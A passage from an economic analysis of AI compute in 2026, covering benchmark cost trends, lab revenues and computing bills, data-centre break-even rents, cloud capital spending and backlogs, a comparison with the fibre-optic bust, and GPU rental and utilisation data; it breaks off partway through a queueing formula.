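The range is based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, and the data end in November 2025. It also reflects the cost of top scores, which may be more than most customers would pay. A lab can run a model for a very long time to set a record, then sell it at a much cheaper setting.

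To find out how much progress depended on higher spending, Gundlach and colleagues compared the yearly rise in scores among the best-value models with and without controlling for cost. The table applies their results to a model that starts the year scoring 50 per cent.

| Benchmark | Score after a year, actual trend | Score after a year, cost held constant |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 79% | 66% |
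| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 75% | 71% |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 93% | 90% |

On the researchers' logit scale, holding cost constant roughly halved the measured rate of progress in science but reduced it much less in software and mathematics. They suggest that reinforcement learning, which can improve a model without making each run more expensive, did more for software and mathematics. If they are right, labs paid for much of that progress during training, and the benchmark costs exclude that computing.

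Agents can more than offset efficiency gains by using many more tokens on more ambitious tasks. Suppose a job last year used 1 million tokens and cost $7. This year the price per token is a seventh of what it was, but a more ambitious job uses ten times as many tokens, so it costs $10, or 43 per cent more. If the whole price cut came from efficiency, the new job also needs 43 per cent more computing. If computing per token fell only 3.5-fold and the rest of the price cut came from halving the markup, the new job needs 2.9 times as much computing as the old one.

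A customer who paid $700 for 100 jobs last year can now repeat them for $1 each, or $100 in total. To spend $700 again, the customer must also find 60 longer jobs worth at least $10 each. Longer tasks therefore support total spending only if customers have enough valuable ones to give to agents.

Some of the computing work grows faster than the number of tokens. A model rereads its growing KV cache for every token, so a single run that is ten times longer requires about 100 times as much of this reading, unless the agent summarises old material or splits the job among several agents. Tokens per job can also fall. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, solved FrontierMath problems with far fewer tokens than o4-mini.

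Better hardware and software are also increasing how much agentic work the world's processors can do. Epoch AI estimates in *Data Insights* that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At that rate, agentic work would have to grow 4.6-fold a year to keep the same share of the world's processors busy.

### Who pays for the next model

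Labs pay for research computing with revenue from earlier models or money from investors, because it earns nothing until a model goes on sale. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while the share spent on computing rose from 48 to 58 per cent. Computing costs therefore rose by about $4.3 billion, equal to about 80 per cent of the $5.4 billion increase in revenue.

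One quarter's results do not establish a trend. About half of Anthropic's computing bill was for short-term capacity, which costs much more than its long-term contracts and which it plans to replace. The share was also higher in the first quarter, when the half-year totals imply that computing took around 70 per cent of revenue. TechCrunch, which found the new figures in the filing, thought the weaker margin was probably temporary.

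The growth rates are harder to sustain. If Anthropic's computing bill keeps growing fourfold a year and its revenue grows only threefold, computing will take 77 per cent of revenue after one year and all of it after two. Investors or suppliers would then have to cover salaries and everything else. Dina reports that one supplier, the chip designer Broadcom, has already agreed to absorb losses on a $63 billion lease of its chips if Anthropic defaults.

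Cheap models could do the most damage if followers copy each advance before the lab that made it has recovered its costs. Further efficiency gains don't help that lab, because the followers can use them too. Investors might fund a few more rounds in the hope that rivals give up first, but they have little reason to keep paying for research whose benefits go to competitors' customers.

The labs' best argument is that a stronger model can do work that cheaper ones can't do at any price. If a single mistake ruins a 500-step job, a model that gets 99.9 per cent of steps right finishes 61 per cent of such jobs, while one that gets 99 per cent right finishes fewer than 1 per cent. At $10 an attempt for the stronger model and $1 for the weaker one, with free checking, a finished job costs about $16 on the stronger model and about $152 on the weaker one, which needs about 152 attempts. If each attempt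 takes hours, the weaker model is too slow to be useful for this job, even if it is free.

Data from Gundlach and colleagues offer some support for this. In November 2025, many of the best-value models at low and middle costs on the science questions were open-weight, but the models with the fewest errors were mostly closed. Anthropic's revenue growth during the price cuts of 2026 also suggests that many customers wanted more than a cheaper version of last year's abilities.

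But the reply has to hold for every new model. Once followers reach 99.9 per cent, they can do the 500-step job too, and the lab needs customers with longer or harder work. Long jobs that nobody could automate before may be worth a great deal, so labs could keep finding such customers for years. They would fail if the remaining work were too rare, or too hard to check, to pay for the next round of research.

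If it did fail, the labs would cut research first, because serving customers pays for itself. Data centres would lose the demand from research, although customers' existing AI work could continue on cheaper models. The immediate loss might be modest compared with the world's total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. Halving that use would have freed 5 to 7.5 per cent, less than a month's growth in world capacity at the recent rate. Several labs would probably cut back together, since the same cheap models would be undercutting all of them, and that would free much more.

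## What data centres must earn and who has promised to pay

Whether cheap models leave a data-centre owner short of money depends on how much rent the owner needs to recover its investment and who has agreed to pay that rent.

### The break-even rent

To cover its costs, an owner needs this much for each GPU-hour it rents out:

*break-even rent = (yearly cost of chips + yearly cost of building + yearly running costs) ÷ (8,760 hours × utilisation)*

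Utilisation here is the share of hours that somebody pays for. The owner has to spread the purchase price *K*, with interest at rate *r*, over the *n* years the equipment lasts. As with a mortgage, this comes to a fixed yearly payment of *K × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))*.

This example assumes that an owner spends $60,000 on each processor and everything around it. 财联社 reports that chips and other short-lived assets took about 75 per cent of Microsoft's capital expenditure in the quarter to September 2026, up from 50 per cent a year before. On that split, $45,000 goes on the processor and its share of the servers, and $15,000 on the building and power equipment. In an interview that excessreturnspod published as *Full Transcript*, the technology analyst Azeem Azhar calls six years a reasonable period for writing off the chips. The other inputs are also round assumptions: the building lasts 20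 years, capital costs 10 per cent a year, and each processor draws 2 kilowatts, including cooling, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Item | Cost per processor per year |
|---|---|
| Chips and servers | $10,332 |
| Building and power equipment | $1,762 |
| Electricity | $1,402 |
| Staff and repairs | $1,500 |
| Total | $14,996 |

If customers pay for 80 per cent of the hours, the owner needs $2.14 an hour. The answer changes a lot with the life of the chips and with utilisation:

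| Useful life of chips | 60% utilisation | 80% utilisation | 95% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $2.85 | $2.14 | $1.80 |
| 4 years | $3.59 | $2.69 | $2.27 |
| 3 years | $4.33 | $3.25 | $2.73 |

Financing costs matter less. Raising them from 10 to 15 per cent a year increases the six-year figure at 80 per cent utilisation from $2.14 to $2.45.

Once the owner has bought the equipment, the remaining costs are electricity, staff and repairs, which come to about 41 cents per rented hour. An owner who can't get the break-even rent of $2.14 will therefore keep renting at $1, because that loses less money than switching off. So rents can fall far below break-even before any capacity leaves the market.

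Some owners currently earn far more than they need to break even. Azhar, drawing on SpaceX's stock-market filing, says the company had spent about $26 billion on the capacity behind two contracts with Anthropic and Google, and that Anthropic's payments alone would recover that sum in 21 months. That is $1.24 billion a month, or 57 per cent of the outlay each year, compared with the 25 per cent that the owner in the example needs to break even.

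### From rent to the price of a token

A processor that produces 1,000 tokens a second across all its users makes 3.6 million an hour, so $2.14 of rent comes to 59 cents per million tokens. A company that sells tokens directly from its own processors earns:

*income per GPU-hour = price per million tokens × millions of tokens per hour*

| Change | Price per million tokens | Tokens per hour | Income per GPU-hour |
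|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $0.60 | 3.6 million | $2.16 |
| Output doubles, price halves | $0.30 | 7.2 million | $2.16 |
| Output triples, price halves | $0.30 | 10.8 million | $3.24 |
| Output doubles, price falls by three-quarters | $0.15 | 7.2 million | $1.08 |

A collapse in token prices therefore does not hurt the owner if each processor produces proportionately more tokens and customers buy them. The owner earns less when prices fall faster than output rises.

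Owners of older chips are especially likely to end up in that position. In Gundlach and colleagues' figures for science questions, open-weight prices fall 4.6-fold a year, with better algorithms accounting for a 3.2-fold fall and cheaper hardware for the rest. Owners of older chips can use the better algorithms, but they don't benefit from cheaper hardware unless they buy it. If an old chip does 3.2 times as much work and the price of each piece of work falls 4.6-fold, the chip's hourly income falls by about 30 per cent.

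An owner who expects the hourly price to fall 30 per cent every year has to charge about $4.00 in the first year, rather than $2.14, to break even over six years, because by the sixth it will get only 67 cents. Shortages can delay that fall for a long time, though. Vontobel points out that Nvidia chips from 2020 still earn money in working data centres, and thinks owners may be writing off their equipment too quickly while supply stays tight.

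A lab that rents processors has to charge more than 59 cents per million tokens to cover its computing bill, because it also rents many processors for research. If serving customers accounts for a third of that bill, the upper limit of Anthropic's estimate, the lab has to charge three times as much, or about $1.78. If a price war pushed the price down to $1, revenue would still cover the cost of serving customers, but not the full rent on the research processors.

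### Capital expenditure and what customers spend

Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, notes that the figure includes robots and satellites as well as data centres. Alphabet plans to spend $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026, more than double the $91.4 billion it spent in 2025, according to Shontell (2026), in *Alphabet's chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning*. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the quarter to September and had earlier forecast $175 billion for the year.

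The companies have mostly described their 2027 spending plans without giving figures. Amazon promises to spend "meaningfully more" (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*), and Alphabet "significantly more". *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) puts Alphabet's expected spending at $300 billion, though its finance chief said the company would give details only in the fourth quarter.

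Analysts' average forecast for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together is $723 billion in 2026 and $993 billion in 2027, according to 龙 (2026), in *Jefferies警告“2008时刻*. In late July the figures were $695 billion and $870 billion, Open Magazine reported in *US AI Boom Risks 'Massive Capital Destruction' as China Gains Edge* (2026). The 2027 forecast rose by $123 billion in under three months, while token prices were falling.

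Customers spend much less than this. Azhar's team estimated that spending on generative AI outside China came to $110 billion in the year to June 2026, and had reached an annual rate of $175 billion in June. The team tried to count each dollar only once as it passes from the user to the app, the lab and the cloud. The estimate also includes what labs spend on training, some of which comes from investors rather than customers.

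Comparing $723 billion with $110 billion exaggerates the problem, because a data centre earns revenue for years. If it must earn 25 per cent of its outlay each year, as in the example, spending in 2026 requires about $181 billion of annual revenue, and spending in 2027 requires another $248 billion. The total of $429 billion is about two and a half times the June revenue rate. Azhar says the industry's revenue tripled between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, so another year of such growth would be enough to reach that total.

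The comparison is rough in both directions. Some of the capital expenditure isn't for AI, and some AI processors improve Google's search results or Meta's advertising, which earns money that Azhar's total leaves out. But the labs and app makers keep part of what customers pay, and the data centres of 2025 also need to earn a return. Customers' spending on AI has room to grow. Azhar cites Ramp's finding that the median company among its 70,000 customers, which lean towards technology, spends $11 per employee per month on AI.

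By the same test, Amazon's $220 billion of spending would need about $55 billion of extra revenue a year, and the company's own forecast exceeds that. Andy Jassy, its chief executive, expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40 per cent in 2027, which would add at least $74 billion to the current annual rate of $184 billion. But that is a chief executive's forecast, and Amazon will have spent "meaningfully more" again by then.

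ServerNews' *Jefferies* (2026) mentions a study which concluded that the AI industry must earn $6 trillion a year by 2031 to keep paying for the infrastructure needed to meet expected demand. Revenue would have to roughly double every year for five years from $175 billion. It has recently grown faster than that, but few industries have kept up such a pace once they were large.

### The two largest tenants

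Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion of its $17 billion revenue on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Shontell wrote in mid-October that new figures suggested the company's growth might have flattened. That would matter a great deal because Anthropic's computing bill has been growing fourfold a year.

Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI shows how large OpenAI's bills have become. Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI in the three months to September, according to its quarterly filing, as reported by TechCrunch and relayed in dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). That figure includes a share of OpenAI's sales as well as payment for computing. It is about 66 per cent above the quarterly average for the financial year to June, when the total was $24.1 billion. In October 2025 OpenAI also committed to buying a further $250 billion of Azure cloud services from Microsoft.

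Jefferies says that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic makes a profit, and estimates that together they owe about half of the $2.34 trillion backlog at Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, or about $1.17 trillion. A backlog is revenue that customers have contracted to pay but the cloud company has not yet earned. If the contracts run for six years on average, the two labs have promised about $195 billion a year. Anthropic currently spends on computing at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, and OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft also run at $40 billion a year. OpenAI pays other suppliers too, so the total is higher than $80 billion, but the labs would probably still have to raise their payments a good deal to meet their commitments.

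Anthropic and OpenAI have raised their computing bills faster than that before. If Anthropic's bill quadrupled again and OpenAI's tripled, their combined bill would pass $195 billion within a year. Revenue has to keep up, or investors have to keep paying the difference. Cheap models threaten both sources of money by taking customers and making investors doubt that the labs can win them back.

### How lower model prices reach the owner

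How quickly a fall in token prices affects a data-centre owner depends on what the owner sells. A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model and charges by the token is affected at once. One that rents out processors by the hour is affected when customers seek lower rents or need fewer machines. One that has leased a whole site to a lab for five years may not be affected until the lease ends or the lab stops paying.

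Suppose an owner rents 100,000 processors to a lab at $2.50 an hour each for five years. The lab pays for every hour, whether or not it uses them, so the owner takes in $2.19 billion a year against costs of $1.5 billion. After two years, competition from open-weight models has cut the lab's revenue and it defaults. The owner finds other tenants, but they pay $1.50 an hour and rent only 80 per cent of the hours. Income drops to $1.05 billion a year, and a yearly profit of $690 million becomes a yearly loss of $450 million. After three years at the lower rent, the losses have used up nearly all the profit from the first two years, and the chips have one year of useful life left.

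So the contract gave the owner two good years but did not make the lab able to pay. It may also have made the owner too confident, because the accounts looked healthy until the default.

Contracts often form a chain. A lab rents from a cloud company, which may rent the processors from a smaller specialist, known as a neocloud, that has borrowed to buy them. The cloud company still owes the neocloud if the lab fails, and the neocloud still owes its lenders if the cloud company doesn't renew its lease. Shontell reports that private loans to AI-related companies have passed $200 billion by some estimates, often to neoclouds and to companies set up for a single project. These borrowers have no income from other businesses, such as a search engine or online shop, to help repay their loans.

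Large companies have also taken on other companies' risk. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's filing for September 2026 lists $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment. If a tenant in one of those buildings stops paying, Alphabet must pay instead. The filing also lists $924.4 billion of promised purchases and $130.5 billion of leases that have not begun. Together these are nearly twice the $567.7 billion that customers have promised to Alphabet. Part of the spending is for Google's other businesses, including video rights, so it needn't match what customers have promised, but Alphabet can't simply cancel its plans if its customers cancel theirs.

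### Christopher Wood's credit argument

Christopher Wood, global head of equity strategy at Jefferies, has long forecast "massive capital destruction in the US" as business moves to cheap Chinese open-source models. Open Magazine quoted the phrase in July 2026, when Wood called this outcome the "base case". Wood's October note added an argument about credit.

The backlog at Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle reached $2.34 trillion at the end of June, up 186 per cent in a year. Two unprofitable labs owe about half of it. Wood says the cloud companies have therefore in effect made the labs huge unsecured loans, and compares building data centres on tenants' promises to the housing credit that collapsed in 2008. Jefferies' analysts estimate that the two labs supplied about 45 per cent of the revenue of Google's cloud platform and 25 per cent of Azure's in the second quarter. They expected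 the labs' share at Amazon to rise from 6 per cent to between 12 and 18 per cent in the third quarter.

According to ServerNews, Wood argues that nobody can still assume language models will ever be profitable, now that systems like Kimi K3 have driven down token prices. Cloud companies built their capacity expecting the labs to buy it, so if the labs got into trouble, the cloud companies would too. Wood thinks lenders, not shareholders, will end the boom, and points to Thailand in 1997, where the crisis came when creditors took notice rather than because productivity had disappointed.

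#### The backlog

Company reports make Wood's total plausible. By the end of September, Microsoft's commercial backlog was $677 billion, up 73 per cent in a year, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). Alphabet's was $567.7 billion, and 华尔街见闻 gives $578 billion for Amazon's cloud. These add up to $1.82 trillion, leaving about $520 billion of Wood's total for Oracle, or more if the other three grew a lot over the summer.

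The reports don't break the backlog down by customer, so the claim that two labs owe half of it remains an estimate. It is consistent with what is known about Microsoft, where OpenAI's $250 billion commitment alone equals 37 per cent of the backlog, without subtracting what OpenAI has used since making it.

Calling the backlog a loan is more doubtful, because most of it is payment for computing that the clouds haven't yet supplied. If OpenAI collapsed, Microsoft would keep the processors but lose whatever OpenAI owed for past services, which was $7.2 billion at the end of September, or about 1 per cent of the backlog. Microsoft's exposure is that $7.2 billion plus what it has spent on capacity that nobody else would rent at the same price. The total could be very large, but it is much smaller than the contracts' face value and depends on what other customers will pay.

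The comparison with 2008 also leaves out who would bear the losses. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon together made about $115 billion of operating profit in the quarter to September. The banks of 2008 had borrowed most of what they lent, so modest losses wiped out their capital. Neoclouds are more like those banks, and Wood says their risk is greater.

#### Profits and cash

Wood also claims that the cloud companies' profits are partly an illusion. In the four quarters to June, the four largest cloud spenders' annualised profit rose by $222 billion to $581 billion, while their non-operating income, which includes paper gains on shares in AI companies, rose by $224 billion. A cloud company invests in a lab, the lab spends the money on that company's computing, and a higher valuation for the lab then adds to the cloud company's profit.

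The next quarter's results showed how quickly such gains can reverse, and that Wood's figures understate the underlying business. Alphabet's net income fell 24 per cent because an $8.66 billion loss on shares replaced a $10.73 billion gain, as Xinhua reported in *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). But its operating income, which excludes such gains and losses, rose 30 per cent. Amazon (2026) also reported slightly lower net income, because the previous year's $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic was not repeated, but its operating income rose from $17.4 billion to $28.1 billion. The combined operating income of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft was about $28 billion higher than a year earlier.

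However, operating profit can overstate how well a company is doing during a building boom. The companies deduct only the year's share of the cost of equipment already in use, and much of what they bought in 2026 has barely reduced their profit so far. Some of that profit also comes from the labs, which pay with investors' money.

Free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, is the better test, and by that measure Wood is right. Jefferies put the four companies' free cash flow at $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and $7 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Alphabet then reported minus $9.1 billion for the third quarter, and Amazon reported minus $42.4 billion for the twelve months to September. Microsoft's free cash flow stayed positive. Alphabet had already raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June, according to Gerut.

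Lenders have shown little alarm so far. The five largest cloud spenders issued $229 billion of bonds in 2026 up to the date of Wood's note, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Wood is right to watch the extra interest that investors demand, but it has risen by only 0.13 to 0.16 percentage points for Amazon, Google and Meta since early June. Even if the larger increase applied to all $229 billion, it would add about $370 million a year to interest costs.

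### Other tenants and income from open models

Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, told Shontell that Wood's thesis was illogical when strong demand had left the company short of capacity. Jassy said that customers were "gobbling it up" almost as fast as Amazon could install chips. Vontobel notes that Microsoft had disclosed an $80 billion Azure backlog that it could not fulfil for lack of power. This is good evidence that data centres are in demand now, but it is a weaker answer to Wood, who is worried about a later date, when much more capacity has opened and the two largest tenants may have run out of money. Some of the current demand comes from those two tenants.

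Porat also defends the investment on grounds of timing. *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI* (Lake, 2026) quotes her as saying, "By the time you need it, it's too late." That is reasonable for one company, since a data centre takes years to build and a rival may take its customers in the meantime. But if every cloud company does the same, together they can easily build too much.

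The more durable reply is that the same processors can run any company's model. Azhar says that an owner can rent its chips to OpenAI or, if open-source models win, directly to the people who use those models. Training needs many processors close together, while inference can be spread over many places and sometimes has to be near its users. A site built for training can still serve most inference, so the owner's main risk is lower rent rather than having no tenants.

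Amazon already does this through Bedrock, its service for running models, which offers Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 alongside models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The number of tokens Bedrock handled rose nearly 17-fold in a year, and Fortune 500 companies' spending on it rose nearly sevenfold. The two figures cover different customers, but they suggest that usage has grown much faster than prices have fallen. Jassy expects six to eight models to become good enough for at least 95 per cent of work within two to three years. That would hurt a lab that hopes to charge a premium but benefit a company that rents out the computers the models run on.

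If a customer switches from Claude to Kimi on Bedrock, Amazon loses its income from selling Claude and gains income from hosting Kimi. Amazon may earn more or less per GPU-hour from Kimi, depending on how it and Anthropic split the revenue from Claude. Amazon also owns part of Anthropic, so its stake loses some value.

Unlike income from a five-year lease, hosting income is exposed to price competition, because any cloud company can host the same weights. Once processors are no longer scarce, each host gains by accepting any price above its running costs. In the earlier example, those were 41 cents an hour, while the break-even price was $2.14. Open models therefore do much more to keep data centres in use than to keep them profitable.

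Owners with low costs would survive such a price war longest. Jassy claims that a cloud company's operating margin is about 35 percentage points lower when it rents capacity from neoclouds than when it leases data centres long term, and that Amazon's own chips lower its costs further. He has an interest in saying so, but the ranking is believable, because a neocloud must pay its lenders and make a profit before the cloud company adds its own margin.

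### The fibre-optic boom

Investors in a technology can lose nearly all their money even as its use grows rapidly. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed. Some of them relied on a popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko estimated that it was doubling about once a year. Traffic on American backbone networks rose from roughly 20,000–35,000 terabytes a month at the end of 2000 to 80,000–140,000 at the end of 2002.

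So traffic quadrupled in the same two years that the industry collapsed. Global Crossing, which had built a network across several continents, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with reported assets of $22.4 billion. Singapore Technologies Telemedia later paid $250 million for 61.5 per cent of the reorganised company, which valued all its shares at about $407 million. WorldCom filed in July 2002 with reported assets of $107 billion. It was the largest bankruptcy in American history at the time, although accounting fraud was a major cause.

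The arithmetic is the same as for tokens. If traffic rises fourfold and the price of carrying it falls by 90 per cent, income falls by 60 per cent. Prices could fall that far because the cables were already in the ground and cost little to operate. Supply was already too large, and new equipment at each end increased it further by letting a single strand carry many more signals, just as better algorithms let an old processor produce more tokens.

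Bankruptcy didn't remove the excess, because the buyers could charge less than the original owners. The same could happen with data centres. Suppose a processor and its share of the building originally cost $60,000, and a buyer pays 30 per cent of that when the processor has four years left. At 80 per cent utilisation, the buyer would break even by charging about $1.10 an hour. Every owner who paid full price and needs $2.14 an hour would have to compete with that rate.

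Telecoms companies also sold capacity to one another and counted the proceeds as revenue, which made demand look stronger than it was. Cloud companies that invest in AI labs and then get the money back as rent could be suspected of inflating demand in the same way. But the labs use the computing they pay for, whereas some of the telecoms swaps involved capacity that neither side needed.

The largest difference so far is that much of the fibre lay unused for years, while customers are taking up AI processors about as fast as owners can install them. The builders also differ, because Global Crossing had little income apart from its network, whereas Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon could write off a failed data centre and still make money.

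Processors also cost much more to run than cables do. A sensible owner won't rent out a processor for less than its electricity and upkeep cost, so computing has a much higher price floor than bandwidth had.

Chips age far faster than fibre-optic cable. A cable laid in 1999 could still carry traffic twenty years later, so the telecoms glut lasted until demand caught up, and later users got cheap bandwidth for decades. A glut of processors should clear sooner, provided that owners stop buying new ones, because within several years the chips wear out or become too inefficient to justify the cost of their electricity. That is some comfort to the industry as a whole, but not to investors who own the chips, because they can't wait ten years for demand to arrive. Judging by Microsoft's recent spending, only about a quarter of the money goes on things that last as long as fibre, such as buildings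 and power connections.

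## What chip rents and utilisation show so far

If there is a glut of data centres, hourly rents should fall well before most owners report losses, because long contracts protect their income for years. Three accounts of the market in 2026 predict different things:

| Account | Token volume | GPU rents | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency is cutting demand for computing | Grows more slowly than computing per token falls | Fall for every kind of chip | Falls |
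| Low prices are raising demand for computing | Grows faster than computing per token falls | Rise, even for old chips | Stays high |
| Supply has outrun demand for other reasons | Keeps growing | Fall, mainly where new capacity opens | Falls |

Chip rents could fall because demand has weakened or because supply has grown. The number of GPU-hours rented can help distinguish the two causes, since customers rent fewer hours despite the lower price if demand has dropped, and more if supply has grown. But no public count of those hours covers the whole market.

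### Rising rents up to October

Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips belong to its Hopper generation, which began shipping in 2022. The B200 and B300 belong to the next generation, Blackwell, and Vera Rubin is the newest. Ornn, a trading platform for AI computing, recorded that rents rose about 160 per cent for the H200 and 35 per cent for the H100 between the start of 2026 and October.

B200 rents rose from a low level. TrendForce, citing the Financial Times, reports that a B200 cost about $3.20 an hour in early 2025 and $2.80 later that year. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that Ornn's figure for the B200 had reached $6.75 by 7 September 2026, and that H100 rents had risen 22 per cent in a month. 정 attributes the H100 increase to companies that could not get enough of the newer chips.

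Rents rose very unevenly. BeInCrypto's *Nvidia's Most Important Rental Chip Just Got 40% Cheaper* reports that the H200's rent fell from $7 to about $4 in three weeks in May. It was back above $7 by early November, so the May fall was not the start of a glut.

On Nvidia's earnings call of 17 November, Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said customers were renewing long leases on Hopper chips at up to twice the original price. B300 rents had risen more than 60 per cent since the chip's launch, while token prices had fallen nearly 60 per cent since May. Kress argued that cheaper tokens had increased usage and so raised demand for computing.

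Kress has a commercial interest in strong demand for chips, and rents could also have risen for other reasons. Liu reports in *Why GPU Server Prices Are Unpredictable* that a shortage of memory chips had quickly pushed up the price of new Nvidia servers. Companies that can't afford a new server may rent an old one instead, which raises rents even if nobody is using more AI. Still, rents rose in the same months that token prices fell, and the figures show that, up to October, efficiency gains had not cut demand enough to leave a surplus of processors.

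Higher chip rents and lower token prices together put pressure on companies that host models. If a processor's rent rises 60 per cent and the price of a token falls 60 per cent, the processor has to produce four times as many tokens to keep rent at the same share of the host's revenue. Better software can provide part of that increase, as can switching to smaller models, which produce more tokens per GPU-hour.

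Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October, up 103 per cent from a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of that. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that the company also raised its growth forecast for the 2028 financial year from 70 to about 75 per cent. Like the cloud companies' capital expenditure, these results reflect the demand that data-centre owners expect, and every chip Nvidia sells adds to the supply of GPU-hours. That supply will grow much further, since Nvidia has commitments of $390 billion to its own suppliers, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

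### Transaction, advertised and implied prices

Published rents for the same chip in the same week can differ by a quarter or more, depending on how the publisher measures them. A transaction index averages what customers paid, while an advertised index uses the rates sellers list. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares one of each for mid-October. The transaction index, which gives more weight to larger rentals and adjusts for extreme prices, was $2.74 an hour. The median of 36 advertised rates from 34 providers was $3.53.

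Advertised rates can also lag the market, because sellers may give private discounts before they change their list prices. TrendForce notes that the largest cloud companies kept their rates almost unchanged in 2025 while rents elsewhere were falling.

An implied price is calculated from other prices, such as the price of a contract tied to future rents, so it can reflect expectations as well as current rentals. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives implied prices for 28 November of $2.95 for the H100, $6.88 for the H200, $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300. It doesn't explain how they were calculated, so they deserve less weight than prices from completed rentals.

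SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, found that the market for leases of under three years had almost stalled for much of 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). The big labs and cloud companies, which could borrow more easily than smaller customers, had taken nearly all new capacity on five-year contracts. Figures for short-term rents were therefore based on a small number of deals, which probably made both the rise and the later fall look steeper than they were for the market as a whole.

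### Signs of a surplus in November

Ornn's transaction index began to fall in the autumn. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) gives each chip's fall from its peak, and the peaks below are calculated from those falls. The September figures are from 정.

| Chip | 7 September | Peak | 23 November | Fall from peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | no figure | $14.30 (mid-October) | $10.87 | 24% |
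| B200 | $6.75 | $9.95 (8 November) | $9.07 | 8.8% |
| H200 | $4.56 | $7.77 (11 November) | $6.53 | 16% |

Rents had risen very fast, and the later falls reversed only part of that rise. The B200 still cost 34 per cent more to rent than in early September, and the H200 cost 43 per cent more.

Rents on Nvidia's advanced chips have clearly fallen, though by how much depends on the contract. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". According to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), The Information found that rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30 to 40 per cent within weeks. Those falls are probably extreme. Eugene Cheah, who runs the hosting company Featherless AI, said the company's new three- to five-year contracts cost 20 per cent less than the average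 in October. SemiAnalysis put the fall in contract rents at 10 per cent in November for the B300 and the GB300, which combines the same graphics processors with Nvidia's own central processors.

#### SpaceX and the returned H200s

SpaceX cut its rate for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. SemiAnalysis reported the cut to its clients, and Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, confirmed it, so this is the best-supported of the reports. Small customers had been paying a premium to get chips at all, and the cut brought their price down to roughly what Anthropic and Google pay for large clusters. Even $10 is several times the break-even rent in the previous section's example.

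The report that Anthropic is returning chips is less certain. SemiAnalysis said Anthropic would not renew its lease on a cluster of about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX was already offering to others from early 2027 at about $5 an hour. IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026) says only that Anthropic "may" decline to renew. Anthropic executives told analysts that its agreement with SpaceX would not continue past the middle of 2027. Musk said Anthropic had told him it was very likely to keep renting and wanted much more, though both sides may be negotiating in public.

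The cluster is also a small part of what Anthropic rents. At $5 an hour each, 50,000 processors cost about $183 million a month, or about 6 per cent of the $3.1 billion a month that Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX from December. Because the chips are older, giving them up looks more like an upgrade than a cut in Anthropic's use of compute. SpaceX faces a larger risk from early 2027, when Anthropic can cancel the agreement with 90 days' notice. Anthropic supplied nearly a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter.

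In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, brokers describe start-ups that seem to have committed to more servers than they could use. This is closer to evidence of weak demand, because the companies renting out the servers are the ones that were supposed to use them. But brokers hear only from companies that want to trade, and a few start-ups with spare servers would be normal in any market.

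#### The congestion index

Utilisation is much harder to observe than rent. A lab with a five-year lease pays for every hour, so the data centre counts as full in its owner's records even if half the processors sit idle. Outsiders therefore have to infer how busy the processors are.

Swerve Research Technologies estimated the utilisation of Anthropic's servers by tracking how long requests waited in a queue. According to 华尔街见闻, Swerve found that utilisation in September was 26 per cent below its peak in January and February. Jefferies, which publicised Swerve's index, linked the decline to the spread of small models.

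Waiting times are a sensitive but awkward guide to utilisation. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with one server and random arrivals:

*average wait ÷ average time to serve a request = utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)*

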